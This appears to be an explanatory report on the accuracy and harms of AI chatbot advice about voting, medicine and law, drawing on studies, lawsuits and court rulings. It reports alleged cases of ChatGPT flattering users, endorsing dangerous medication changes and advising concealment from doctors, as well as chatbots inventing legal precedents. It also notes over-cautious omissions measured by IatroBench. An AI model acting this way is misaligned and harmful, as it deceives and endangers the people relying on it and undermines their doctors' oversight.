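Voting is a useful test of AI answers because deadlines and rules are factual, and a voter who gets one wrong may not find out until it is too late. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR on a study of seven products just before the US midterm elections. The consultancy Dewey Square Group, working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, had put real voters' questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode.

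In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead voters into, for example, missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. For one Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones. The figures come from Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarizes the NPR report.

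Accuracy depended more on the product than on the question. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Anthropic, which makes Claude, told NPR that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the website.

If people relied equally on Claude and ChatGPT, ChatGPT users would follow about 70% fewer wrong answers than Claude users. No wording or format change in the experiments described so far reduced reliance on wrong answers by nearly that much. For questions with a definite official answer, a developer can probably prevent more mistakes by improving accuracy, or by directing people to the election office, than by presenting the AI more modestly. States United Democracy Center's *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings*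 reports that ChatGPT and Google's AI connected voters with authoritative election information less than half the time.

An AI that gives direct answers can also help voters. In a preregistered experiment with 2,474 people in California and Texas, an AI voter guide did more than participants' usual sources to help them choose candidates who matched their policy preferences. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports that they also rated the guide as accurate and trustworthy. The guide drew on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan reference site, so the result may not apply to chatbots that search the open web.

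The NPR report covered wrong answers, not lost votes. A voter who got a false deadline might have checked it, heard the right one from a friend or already registered. Harm is hard to trace to an AI search answer even when the loss is known. The FBI says that an Oregon man used manipulated AI Overviews to convince women he was a professional football player, and that he and an accomplice took $1.3 million from dozens of them (Dupré, 2026, *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*). If the allegation is true, the AI's answers helped the fraud, but romance fraud is much older than AI search, and some of the women might have believed him anyway.

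## Medical advice

People who ask a chatbot about a symptom usually want to know what might be causing it and what to do next. The chatbot can, for example, act as an idea generator on the first question by listing several possible causes, and as an authority on the second by giving one firm instruction about when to see a doctor. Researchers have tested how well people use both kinds of help, mostly with invented patients.

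### Choosing among a chatbot's suggestions

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having a medical problem. Three doctors had written ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms.

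Each participant worked through one or two scenarios. They chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to chat with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a web search or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

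The models did well at naming conditions when the researchers gave them the full scenario, but less well when participants described the problem in their own words.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition when working alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Named a relevant condition in a chat with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Chose the right course of action when working alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

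The participants' own answers were even worse. People using an LLM named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their responses and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. People who weren't assigned an LLM had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, and chose the right course of action about as often.

Rebecca Payne, one of the researchers, says in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that asking an LLM about symptoms "can be dangerous". The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that LLMs made people worse at naming the problem but not detectably worse at deciding what to do about it. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

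Some of the loss happened because participants left out details. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the relevant information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Other participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be.

The rest of the loss came after the model replied. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. If they had listed every condition the model mentioned, they would have named a relevant one about 69% of the time, roughly twice as often as they did.

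This is a serious problem for an idea generator that leaves users to choose between diagnoses. It suggests that a list of possible causes is more useful for discussing with a doctor than for choosing a diagnosis alone. The experiment does not show that a single answer would have been better, because nobody was assigned to get one. Only a third of the suggestions were relevant, so a single diagnosis might often have been wrong.

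A list of possible diagnoses can also help someone who can't judge which is most likely, as long as it says what to do about each one. The doctors' list for the student's headache included cluster headache and subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain. The student doesn't need to know which is more likely, and a chatbot can say directly that the possibility of a bleed is reason enough to go to hospital.

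However, a direct instruction helps only if it is right. Two participants sent the model very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

### Newer models and real conversations

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now several generations old. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but that may not be enough to improve users' results. In the experiment, a model could score above 80% on exam questions about the conditions in a scenario while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right. Tests with LLMs playing patients didn't predict the results either. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and the scenarios they did poorly on were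 different from the ones people did poorly on.

OpenAI's consumer health product, launched in January 2026, made serious errors even in a test that did not rely on users to describe their symptoms. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports 960 responses to variations on 60 cases written by clinicians. The product recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. It recognized strokes and severe allergic reactions, but for diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, it recommended getting checked within 24 to 48 hours. In borderline cases, its advice shifted significantly, mostly towards less urgent care, when the description included friends or relatives playing down the symptoms.

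For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their full chat histories, which contained 15,555 conversations about health. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to rate the safety of ChatGPT's replies from 1 to 7, and counted a conversation as high-risk if its worst reply scored 3 or lower.

Most conversations seemed safe, and the most common score was 7. But between 20.6% and 26.3% were high-risk, depending on the country. The high-risk share was about 8% to 12% for general health information and 40% to 48% for questions about managing a condition. One of the researchers read 128 high-risk conversations and found incorrect or harmful advice in 48% of them and a missing referral to a professional in 44%. Reis found referrals in nearly all replies, but looked at only one reply per question.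 ChatGPT may behave differently midway through a long conversation.

The high-risk share rose with each main generation from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. Part of the rise could come from the scoring. The researchers think newer models may keep people talking for longer, and a longer conversation has more chances to contain one bad reply.

The researchers also had Gemini rate the replies again with a summary of what each user had revealed in earlier conversations. About a quarter of the conversations that had seemed safe were then rated high-risk. Advice on fasting, for example, may be harmless for most adults but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. The share rated high-risk rose most for fitness conversations, from 28–38% to 55–68%. This analysis covered only users who had already disclosed something relevant, and their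 conversations were riskier to begin with. Even so, it shows that some replies were unsuitable for the particular user, and that ChatGPT could often have detected this from earlier conversations. Adding a disclaimer or offering a list of options would not solve this problem.

### Potential harm and omissions

Doctors also ask LLMs for advice, and their questions are harder. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, altering details to protect patients. They compiled 4,249 actions a doctor might take in these cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action on a scale from 1 (taking it could cause severe harm) to 9 (omitting it could cause severe harm). An error counted as severe only if all three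 agreed.

The latest version, from 2026, covers 20 notable LLMs and four clinical tools that search medical references before answering. A doctor who followed an AI's recommendations exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. In more than 80% of the severe errors, the AI failed to recommend something important.

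Some recommendations were bad. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer had reacted severely to an infusion but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, suggested going ahead slowly with precautions, partly because she wanted to continue.

Omissions are harder for a doctor to notice than bad recommendations, because an incomplete plan can look just like a complete one. Instructions that encouraged complete recommendations improved the general-purpose LLMs but made the clinical tools worse.

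These percentages measure potential harm and, as Wu and colleagues say, are not rates of real clinical events. The automated grader was also strict, often marking an action as missing when the AI had only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told.

Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than following advice from any of the LLMs. This comparison is appropriate only if the patient would otherwise get no help, but the patients in these cases had a doctor who was already consulting a specialist.

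### Doctors with good and bad suggestions

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized study with GPT-5.4, a model from 2026. In April of that year, 101 American physicians each wrote plans for six of the benchmark's cases. They used conventional references for two, had access to the model for two, and could use anything they liked for the other two. Their plans scored significantly higher when they had access to AI.

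Physicians who used GPT-5.4 still left out many of its good suggestions, and their plans scored below those of leading LLMs working alone. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 recommended to their own plans, including any bad advice, the combined plans would have outscored both the plans they wrote and GPT-5.4's. They exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case. Like Bean and colleagues' participants, they didn't use helpful suggestions they had been given, so lack of medical knowledge can't be the only reason people do this. However, the scoring rewarded completeness, and a busy doctor may have good reasons to write a shorter plan.

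Another trial tested how incorrect AI suggestions affect physicians' diagnostic reasoning. NEJM Clinician reports that 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases with the option of consulting ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either sound suggestions or suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT. Those who received flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

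Neither the training nor the freedom to ignore ChatGPT fully protected the doctors. But the comparison group had good advice, so the gap between the groups may reflect the benefit of good advice as well as the harm from bad advice. It doesn't show whether flawed suggestions left doctors worse off than no suggestions. Real errors are also rarer than the ones the researchers inserted, and may be easier or harder to spot.

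Doctors might resist bad suggestions better if they recorded their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, though neither trial tested this. Le and colleagues cite evidence that answering first makes radiologists use an AI's advice less, so the best order probably depends on how accurate the AI is. Answering first should help when the model has planted errors, but it could lead to worse diagnoses when the model outperforms the doctor.

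### What ChatGPT allegedly told people

Reports of actual injuries usually describe the harm in more detail than experiments do, but they often include less about the advice that led to it. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet. He replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. His doctors never saw the conversation. ChatGPT may have recommended bromide outright or mentioned it as one of several substitutes, so the case can't show whether presenting ChatGPT as a source of ideas rather than an authority would have helped.

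Several lawsuits against OpenAI describe the conversations in more detail, but only as the plaintiffs' lawyers present them. Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued on 22 July 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before he had a life-threatening pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*). He had spent months asking it about dizziness and unstable blood pressure. According to the complaint, ChatGPT told him to rest in a recliner and said his condition would merit professional attention only after eight to ten more episodes (Quartz, 2026).

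If the complaint is accurate, ChatGPT acted as an authority by explaining the pastor's symptoms and setting a threshold for seeking care, as a doctor might. Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, a press release from one of the groups representing him, also objects to ChatGPT's "sycophantic, authoritative tone" and says ChatGPT appealed to his faith.

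OpenAI replied that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice*. The company also said that treating chatbots as the only explanation for people's medical decisions oversimplifies the issue. Both sides have a legal interest in how they describe ChatGPT's role. Winters accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, which is easier to argue if ChatGPT behaved like a doctor.

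OpenAI has sent mixed messages about that role. In *Not a Doctor*, Harrison Dupré contrasts the company's reply with its January announcement of ChatGPT Health, in which it said that hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. A company can offer a health product and still tell people to see a doctor. But if the allegations are true, Winters got the opposite advice from the model, and a general statement elsewhere would have done little to correct it.

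Bowen Wan, an Amazon software engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026. In a lawsuit filed that October, her parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off her anti-seizure medication (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). According to the complaint, she reduced her daily dose of lamotrigine from 400 milligrams to zero. No court has tested the claim that this contributed to her death (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026). Her parents also allege that ChatGPT advised her to hide the changes from her doctors (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*).

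Here, ChatGPT's alleged role was closer to that of an assistant carrying out a plan. If Wan had already decided to stop the drug, calling the schedule "a suggestion" would probably not have changed how she used it. It would have been safer to refuse to write a schedule and firmly tell her to speak to her neurologist first, which is more authoritative than offering ideas.

David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington state, makes a similar complaint in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. He says ChatGPT helped him choose medications, gave him dosing instructions and reassured him when he went against his doctor. He went into hospital with mental health problems soon after he began consulting it.

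In another lawsuit, over a fatal overdose, Leila Turner-Scott alleges that ChatGPT gave her son Sam false information about drugs and ignored his growing risk. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said the conversations took place on a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. It also said it has since strengthened the model's responses in sensitive situations, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*.

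If these accounts are right, the common problem was that ChatGPT supported a dangerous course of action, more than that it gave one answer. An idea generator can do that too, by helping with whatever the user proposes. How readily the model agrees with users may therefore matter more in such cases than whether it presents its replies as ideas or answers.

### Why nobody can count the injuries

A few lawsuits are not enough to estimate how often chatbots hurt people. Suppose 200 million people ask a chatbot about their health each week, and it seriously injures one in a million of them. That would be 200 injuries a week, or more than 10,000 a year, but most doctors would never knowingly see one. The handful of public cases would look much the same if the true rate were ten times lower.

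DeVerna and colleagues explain why better figures don't exist. When a doctor gives bad advice, there is usually a note in the patient's chart, and when a drug harms someone, a doctor can file a report that regulators combine with others. A chatbot conversation leaves no record outside the company that runs the chatbot, unless the user keeps or shares it. Users may also never realize that anything went wrong. For example, someone who was wrongly reassured by a chatbot may not connect a late diagnosis months afterwards with that conversation.

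Even with a complete transcript, investigators couldn't establish what caused an injury without knowing whether the person followed the advice and what they would have done otherwise. Researchers rarely observe either. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the field, found that studies of people's responses to symptom advice relied largely on what participants said they would do, not on whether they followed the advice or sought care.

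Benefits go unrecorded for the same reasons. If a chatbot persuades someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, the hospital records the heart attack but not the conversation. Injury reports alone would therefore mislead anyone judging whether a chatbot does more harm than good, though they could still reveal a recurring error that a developer could fix.

DeVerna and colleagues propose a right for people to retrieve their health conversations so they can show a doctor. They also want a system for reporting and investigating harmful exchanges, like the one for drugs, and access for independent researchers, because a company that reports on itself decides what counts as harm. These measures would expose sensitive information to more people, so the team calls for strict rules on who can see it.

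Donated conversations, like those that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected, already offer a partial substitute, since they show what the user told the chatbot and what it wrote. To learn whether anyone came to harm, researchers would also need to follow up with the users or, with their consent, link the conversations to medical records. The same data could show whether people act on firm instructions more often than on lists of possibilities.

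### People with no doctor to ask

The case for direct answers is strongest when the alternative is no advice. DeVerna and colleagues note that a chatbot may be the only affordable source of medical advice for people who have no access to care or face language barriers. It can explain a diagnosis in plain words and repeat the explanation at any hour. About a third of American adults used AI for health information or advice as of March 2026. Of those who did, 65% said getting information quickly was a major reason, and 36% said they felt more comfortable looking up health questions privately.

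On the NOHARM cases, following any of the LLMs would be safer than doing nothing, but probably less safe than following a good specialist's advice, because specialists defined the right answers. These cases came from doctors, so the results may not carry over to patients' own questions, but the same product could plausibly help people who would otherwise do nothing and harm those who would otherwise get a good specialist's advice.

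Refusing to give a useful answer can also be harmful. *IatroBench* (2026) scores LLMs from 0 to 4 on the harm that could follow from what they leave out. Some of its scenarios involve harm reduction, which means making a risky practice less dangerous when a person is unlikely to stop. In one of these, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 and Anthropic's Opus averaged 0, so caution does not necessarily lead to such omissions.

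Yet the people who most need a direct answer are often the least able to catch a mistake in it. DeVerna and colleagues point out that chatbots are less accurate in languages other than English. Someone without a doctor also has nobody to correct a wrong dose. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite a 2024 study by Si and colleagues, in which researchers posed as patients with diseases common in poorer countries. ChatGPT suggested unnecessary or harmful medication in 23 of 27 trials, including 16 in which its diagnosis was correct.

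Advice to see a doctor is little use to people who live a day's journey from the nearest one, and a list of three possible diagnoses is not much better. They need to know what they can safely do at home, which medicines to avoid and which signs make the journey worth it. A chatbot can tell them this directly without settling on a cause.

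## Legal advice, and how courts treat warnings

Errors in court documents are better documented than errors in medical advice. In a lawsuit, the other side has a reason to look up every precedent cited, and a judge who finds an invented one may describe it in a public decision. In some lawsuits against the companies behind the AI, judges have also had to decide whether a warning or a link protects a company when its AI is wrong.

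### Invented precedents

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) calls *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline, the first high-profile instance of a lawyer citing AI-invented precedents in a brief. The plaintiff's lawyers had used ChatGPT for research, explaining that their research subscription gave them little access to federal cases. They cited at least six decisions that did not exist, with quotations. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the decisions, the plaintiff's lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had "doubled down" instead of correcting the record.

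These details come from *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It includes three slightly earlier cases from 2023, in Maine, Manchester and Western Australia, all involving people who represented themselves. Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started the database in April 2025. By 23 November 2026 he had found 2,334 cases in dozens of countries (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). A separate British list reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

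Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded Charlotin's database on 12 October 2026 and counted the American entries.

| Who relied on the invented material | US entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People representing themselves | 885 | 59% |
| Lawyers | 587 | 39% |
| Others, such as experts and judges | about 20 | 1% |

The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and there were already 361 for 2026.

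### Why the count is not an error rate

The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It leaves out false citations that nobody noticed. Nobody knows how many court documents people write with AI, so the rate of false citations can't be calculated. The fifteenfold rise in lawyers' cases between 2024 and 2025 could mean that lawyers became more careless, that more of them used AI or that judges became more alert. Charlotin also began collecting cases midway through that period, and recent ones may have been easier to find.

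The count fell during 2026, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better AI models and tools. That is plausible, especially as lawyers' use of AI was probably still growing, but the later figures are incomplete. The total grew by 150 between mid-October and 23 November, but only 117 cases dated from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the added cases were older. The third-quarter figure may therefore still rise.

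Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." He is probably right that invented precedents affect a small share of lawsuits. But they are among the easiest AI errors to catch, because anyone with access to a case database can look them up. Errors are harder to catch when a chatbot cites a real case but misstates what the court decided. If a chatbot wrongly tells a tenant not to contest an eviction, a judge may never see the mistake.

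The number of cases is also a poor measure of how much harm the AI did. In the Western Australian case, a man appealing without a lawyer cited invented precedents to argue that the court could move his case to another state. The court said it had no such power and found no merit in the rest of his appeal, so he would almost certainly have lost even without the AI. For lawyers, the direct costs are usually modest. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 entries. The median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204.

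### What people used the AI for

Most of the people caught were using chatbots, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). They seem to have treated the chatbot as a law library. The clearest example is the lawyers in *Mata*, who turned to ChatGPT because they lacked access to a real law library.

A list of options would not have helped these lawyers, because every precedent on it could have been invented too. What matters is whether the user checks the chatbot's answer against another source. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for possible arguments and then searches a case database for supporting precedents is using the chatbot as an idea generator. If the chatbot invents a case, it does no harm, because the lawyer won't find the case in the database.

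Most lawyers can check a citation quickly, and doing so is part of their job. *Mata* was also famous by the end of 2023. The hundreds of later cases therefore show that some professionals don't check even when they have good reason to. The database doesn't count the lawyers who started checking after reading about *Mata*, so it isn't evidence that publicity had no effect.

Unlike lawyers, people without legal representation may have no subscription to a case database and no training in reading precedents. Riana Pfefferkorn, who analysed Charlotin's database for Stanford Law School, argues that they depend on cheap AI tools because most Americans can't afford a lawyer. Willison quotes her calling it a scandal that the tools have "betrayed" so many of these people. Without the tools, they might get no advice at all. The database also doesn't record the people whom a chatbot helped to file a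 sound claim.

Some users may not have meant to consult an AI. In November 2026, The Guardian reported that a senior British prosecutor had cited an imaginary case in the High Court, and that it understood the reference came from an AI answer in a web search. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory", according to the extract quoted by guestposter (2026) in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* In *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, the German law firm TCI Law calls this kind of product "imposed AI" and suggests that people who meant to use an ordinary search engine may be less aware of the risk than those who choose to open a chatbot. That seems likely, though nobody has tested it on lawyers.

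Tools designed for lawyers appear in the database too. Only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers name a tool. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, while roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to the profession, such as CoCounsel or Lexis. These counts don't show whether specialist tools are safer or more dangerous than ChatGPT, because the database doesn't record how many lawyers use each one. The named tool also isn't necessarily the source of the errors. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a lawyer listed two legal research products among her sources, but the court did not establish which source had produced the errors.

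A specialist tool's reputation does not excuse the person who relies on it. In *Farris*, an April 2026 case in which a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a federal appeals court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". Blanchard and colleagues observe that courts treat invented citations as a failure of professional checking, not as an excusable fault in the tool. A chatbot's warning can only weaken a lawyer's excuse. Judges also care about honesty. In *Fletcher*, the court fined the lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming.

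### The airline that answered for its chatbot

Customers don't have a lawyer's duty to check what a chatbot tells them, and this helped decide *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares. It suggested that he could book at once and claim the lower bereavement fare afterwards. Staff later told him that the airline did not allow this.

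According to Lerners, a Canadian law firm, the chatbot told Moffatt to apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the words "bereavement fares" in its reply linked to a page that said the discount could not be claimed retroactively. Moffatt could have discovered the mistake by opening the link, but he didn't. Most participants in the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues never opened a source either.

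The tribunal treated his claim as negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on. It held the airline responsible for its chatbot and, according to Business Law Today, ruled that customers cannot be expected to check one part of a company's website against another. It awarded him about C$650 plus interest and fees.

Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them, so the tribunal found that it had "not proven a contractual defence" (*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, quoted in Daly, 2024). The ruling leaves open whether a clearly worded term would have protected the airline. A general notice that the chatbot might be wrong would probably not have been enough, because a customer can reasonably expect an airline to know its own refund policy.

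### Warnings that a journalist had already taken to heart

Warnings helped the company most in *Walters v. OpenAI*. A journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun rights group. ChatGPT wrongly said that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of fraud and embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and a Georgia state court ruled for the company in May 2025 without a trial.

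According to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), the court found that "a reasonable reader in [the journalist]'s position" could not have taken the output as fact. Riehl, the journalist, had seen several warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, but he also had other reasons for doubt. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that he sat on the foundation's board, knew that AI invents things, and knew that this version's training data ended before the lawsuit was filed. He found the claim suspicious and established within 90 minutes that it was false.

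The warnings therefore counted in OpenAI's favour, but only alongside everything else Riehl knew. Someone who had never heard of the foundation and had skipped the warnings would be in a different position. The case also can't show that warnings make people careful, because Riehl would probably have doubted the answer even without them.

OpenAI also had a defence that did not depend on what Riehl believed. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) lists three grounds for the decision. One was that Walters, as a public figure, had to show "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. Mealey's *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host’s Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (2025) reports that he could not meet this standard even if a reader had believed ChatGPT.

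Walters had argued that disclaimers should not carry much weight. He compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but" before repeating a rumour, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025). This is a fair objection to treating any disclaimer as a complete defence, since a rumour can ruin a reputation even when the person repeating it admits to being unsure. In this case, however, the user checked the claim and rejected it.

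### Google's links did not protect it

In its ruling on AI Overviews of 28 May 2026, the Munich regional court looked more closely at how an answer's form affects readers (LG München I, 2026). A publishing house and its subsidiary had complained about what appeared when people searched for the publisher's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested. The AI Overview answered that yes, the business was known for dubious practices, and linked it to unrelated companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publisher.

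Google argued that it only ran a search engine and displayed other people's information. Under German case law, a search engine is normally liable for pages it links to only after someone reports an obvious violation. The court held that this protection did not apply, because the AI Overview was Google's own statement. The overview evaluated the results in its own words, opened with a "yes", and arranged the answer under new headings, including one on what readers should do. Above all, it contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages.

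Role framing was therefore part of the legal reasoning, because the features that made the AI Overview read like an authority's answer also helped to establish it as Google's own statement. A more tentative format might have weakened that part of the argument, but the overview would still have invented a connection between the companies.

Google also argued that readers could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that this might be true but ruled that it made no difference. It compared the AI Overview to a newspaper headline. A publisher can be liable for a headline even if the article corrects it, because some people read only the headline. The AI Overview made sense without the links and gave no sign that it might be unreliable, so readers had little reason to check. Google had launched the feature with the promise that Search would do the work for users,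 and the court added that it would be far less useful if everyone had to open every link.

The judgment leaves open what a clear warning would have achieved. AI Overviews now end with a small grey note that AI responses may include mistakes, but TCI Law points out that it is unclear from the judgment whether this note was there in January 2026, when the false answers appeared. The firm doubts that such an inconspicuous note would be enough, and suggests a prominent one at the top as a quick first step.

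The ruling is also only an interim injunction. It orders Google to stop repeating the false claims but awards no damages, and a full trial could reach a different result. The court refused the publisher's request on two of the disputed statements. Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) reports that Google announced on 12 June that it would appeal. Google told The Decoder that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and not the way AI Overviews work in general (*Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*). There was no public sign of a decision on the appeal by early December.

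### Comparing the three rulings

| | *Moffatt* | *Walters* | Munich ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the false statement | Chatbot on an airline's own website | ChatGPT | AI Overview above search results |
| Who read it | A customer, who acted on it | A journalist, who checked it and rejected it | Anyone who made the search |
| Who sued | The customer | The man it described | The businesses it described |
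| Warning or link | Link to the correct policy | Several warnings about errors | Links to sources |
| Legal claim | Negligent misrepresentation | Defamation | Violation of a company's personality rights |
| Result | Airline paid about C$650 | OpenAI won | Google had to stop, subject to appeal |

These rulings come from three legal systems and answer different questions, so they shouldn't be read as a trend. Moffatt had to show that the airline was careless and that he had relied on its chatbot. Walters had to meet a demanding standard of fault. The German publisher didn't have to prove fault, because it was seeking an injunction. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood in the Munich case ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. None of the three decisions binds courts in the other two countries.

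In both cases where a company relied on readers to follow links, that defence failed. The warnings in *Walters* worked as a defence, but the reader had taken them seriously. That case doesn't cover the most common situation, in which someone has seen a warning many times and acts on the answer anyway.

A warning may help a company in court without making users any safer. Judges ask what a reasonable reader would have understood, while experimenters measure what people do. The standard ChatGPT notice had no detectable effect on the medical students who saw it, but it could still count in the company's favour. A developer that judges its warnings by their legal value may therefore think it has dealt with a risk that its users still face.

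Stricter liability also has a downside for users. TCI Law notes that the safest course for Google would be to stop its AI from making any negative statement about a person or company. Someone who pasted in a suspicious email and asked whether it was a scam would then get no useful answer.

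## What happens when people use AI for ideas

Presenting an AI as an idea generator protects people only if they keep treating its output as ideas and if ideas do less harm than answers. Records of real conversations provide a partial test of the first assumption, but they don't compare one framing with another. Experiments on brainstorming and writing, and a few reported cases of delusion, provide evidence on the second.

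### What people ask for

People seldom use chatbots to get ideas. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used automated tools to classify a representative sample of conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans up to July 2025. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of them. *How2Everything* (2026) reports that creative ideation made up only 3.9%, compared with 18.3% for requests for specific facts. Ideation made up 3.1% and 4.7% of conversations in two public collections of chatbot conversations.

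The same research sorted messages by what the user wanted. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* classifies 49% as asking, 40% as doing (having ChatGPT produce something) and 11% as expressing, and concludes that people value ChatGPT most as an adviser. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) reported that asking was still the largest category outside work. People were more than twice as likely at work as elsewhere to have ChatGPT complete a task or create something. Claude's users more often want a finished product. According to *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a June 2026 Anthropic report classified 93% of Claude conversations as producing an "artifact".

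People can ask a chatbot for something without deferring to it, as when they want suggestions for dinner. But even if a general chatbot were labeled an idea generator, people would still use it mostly for facts, instructions and finished text.

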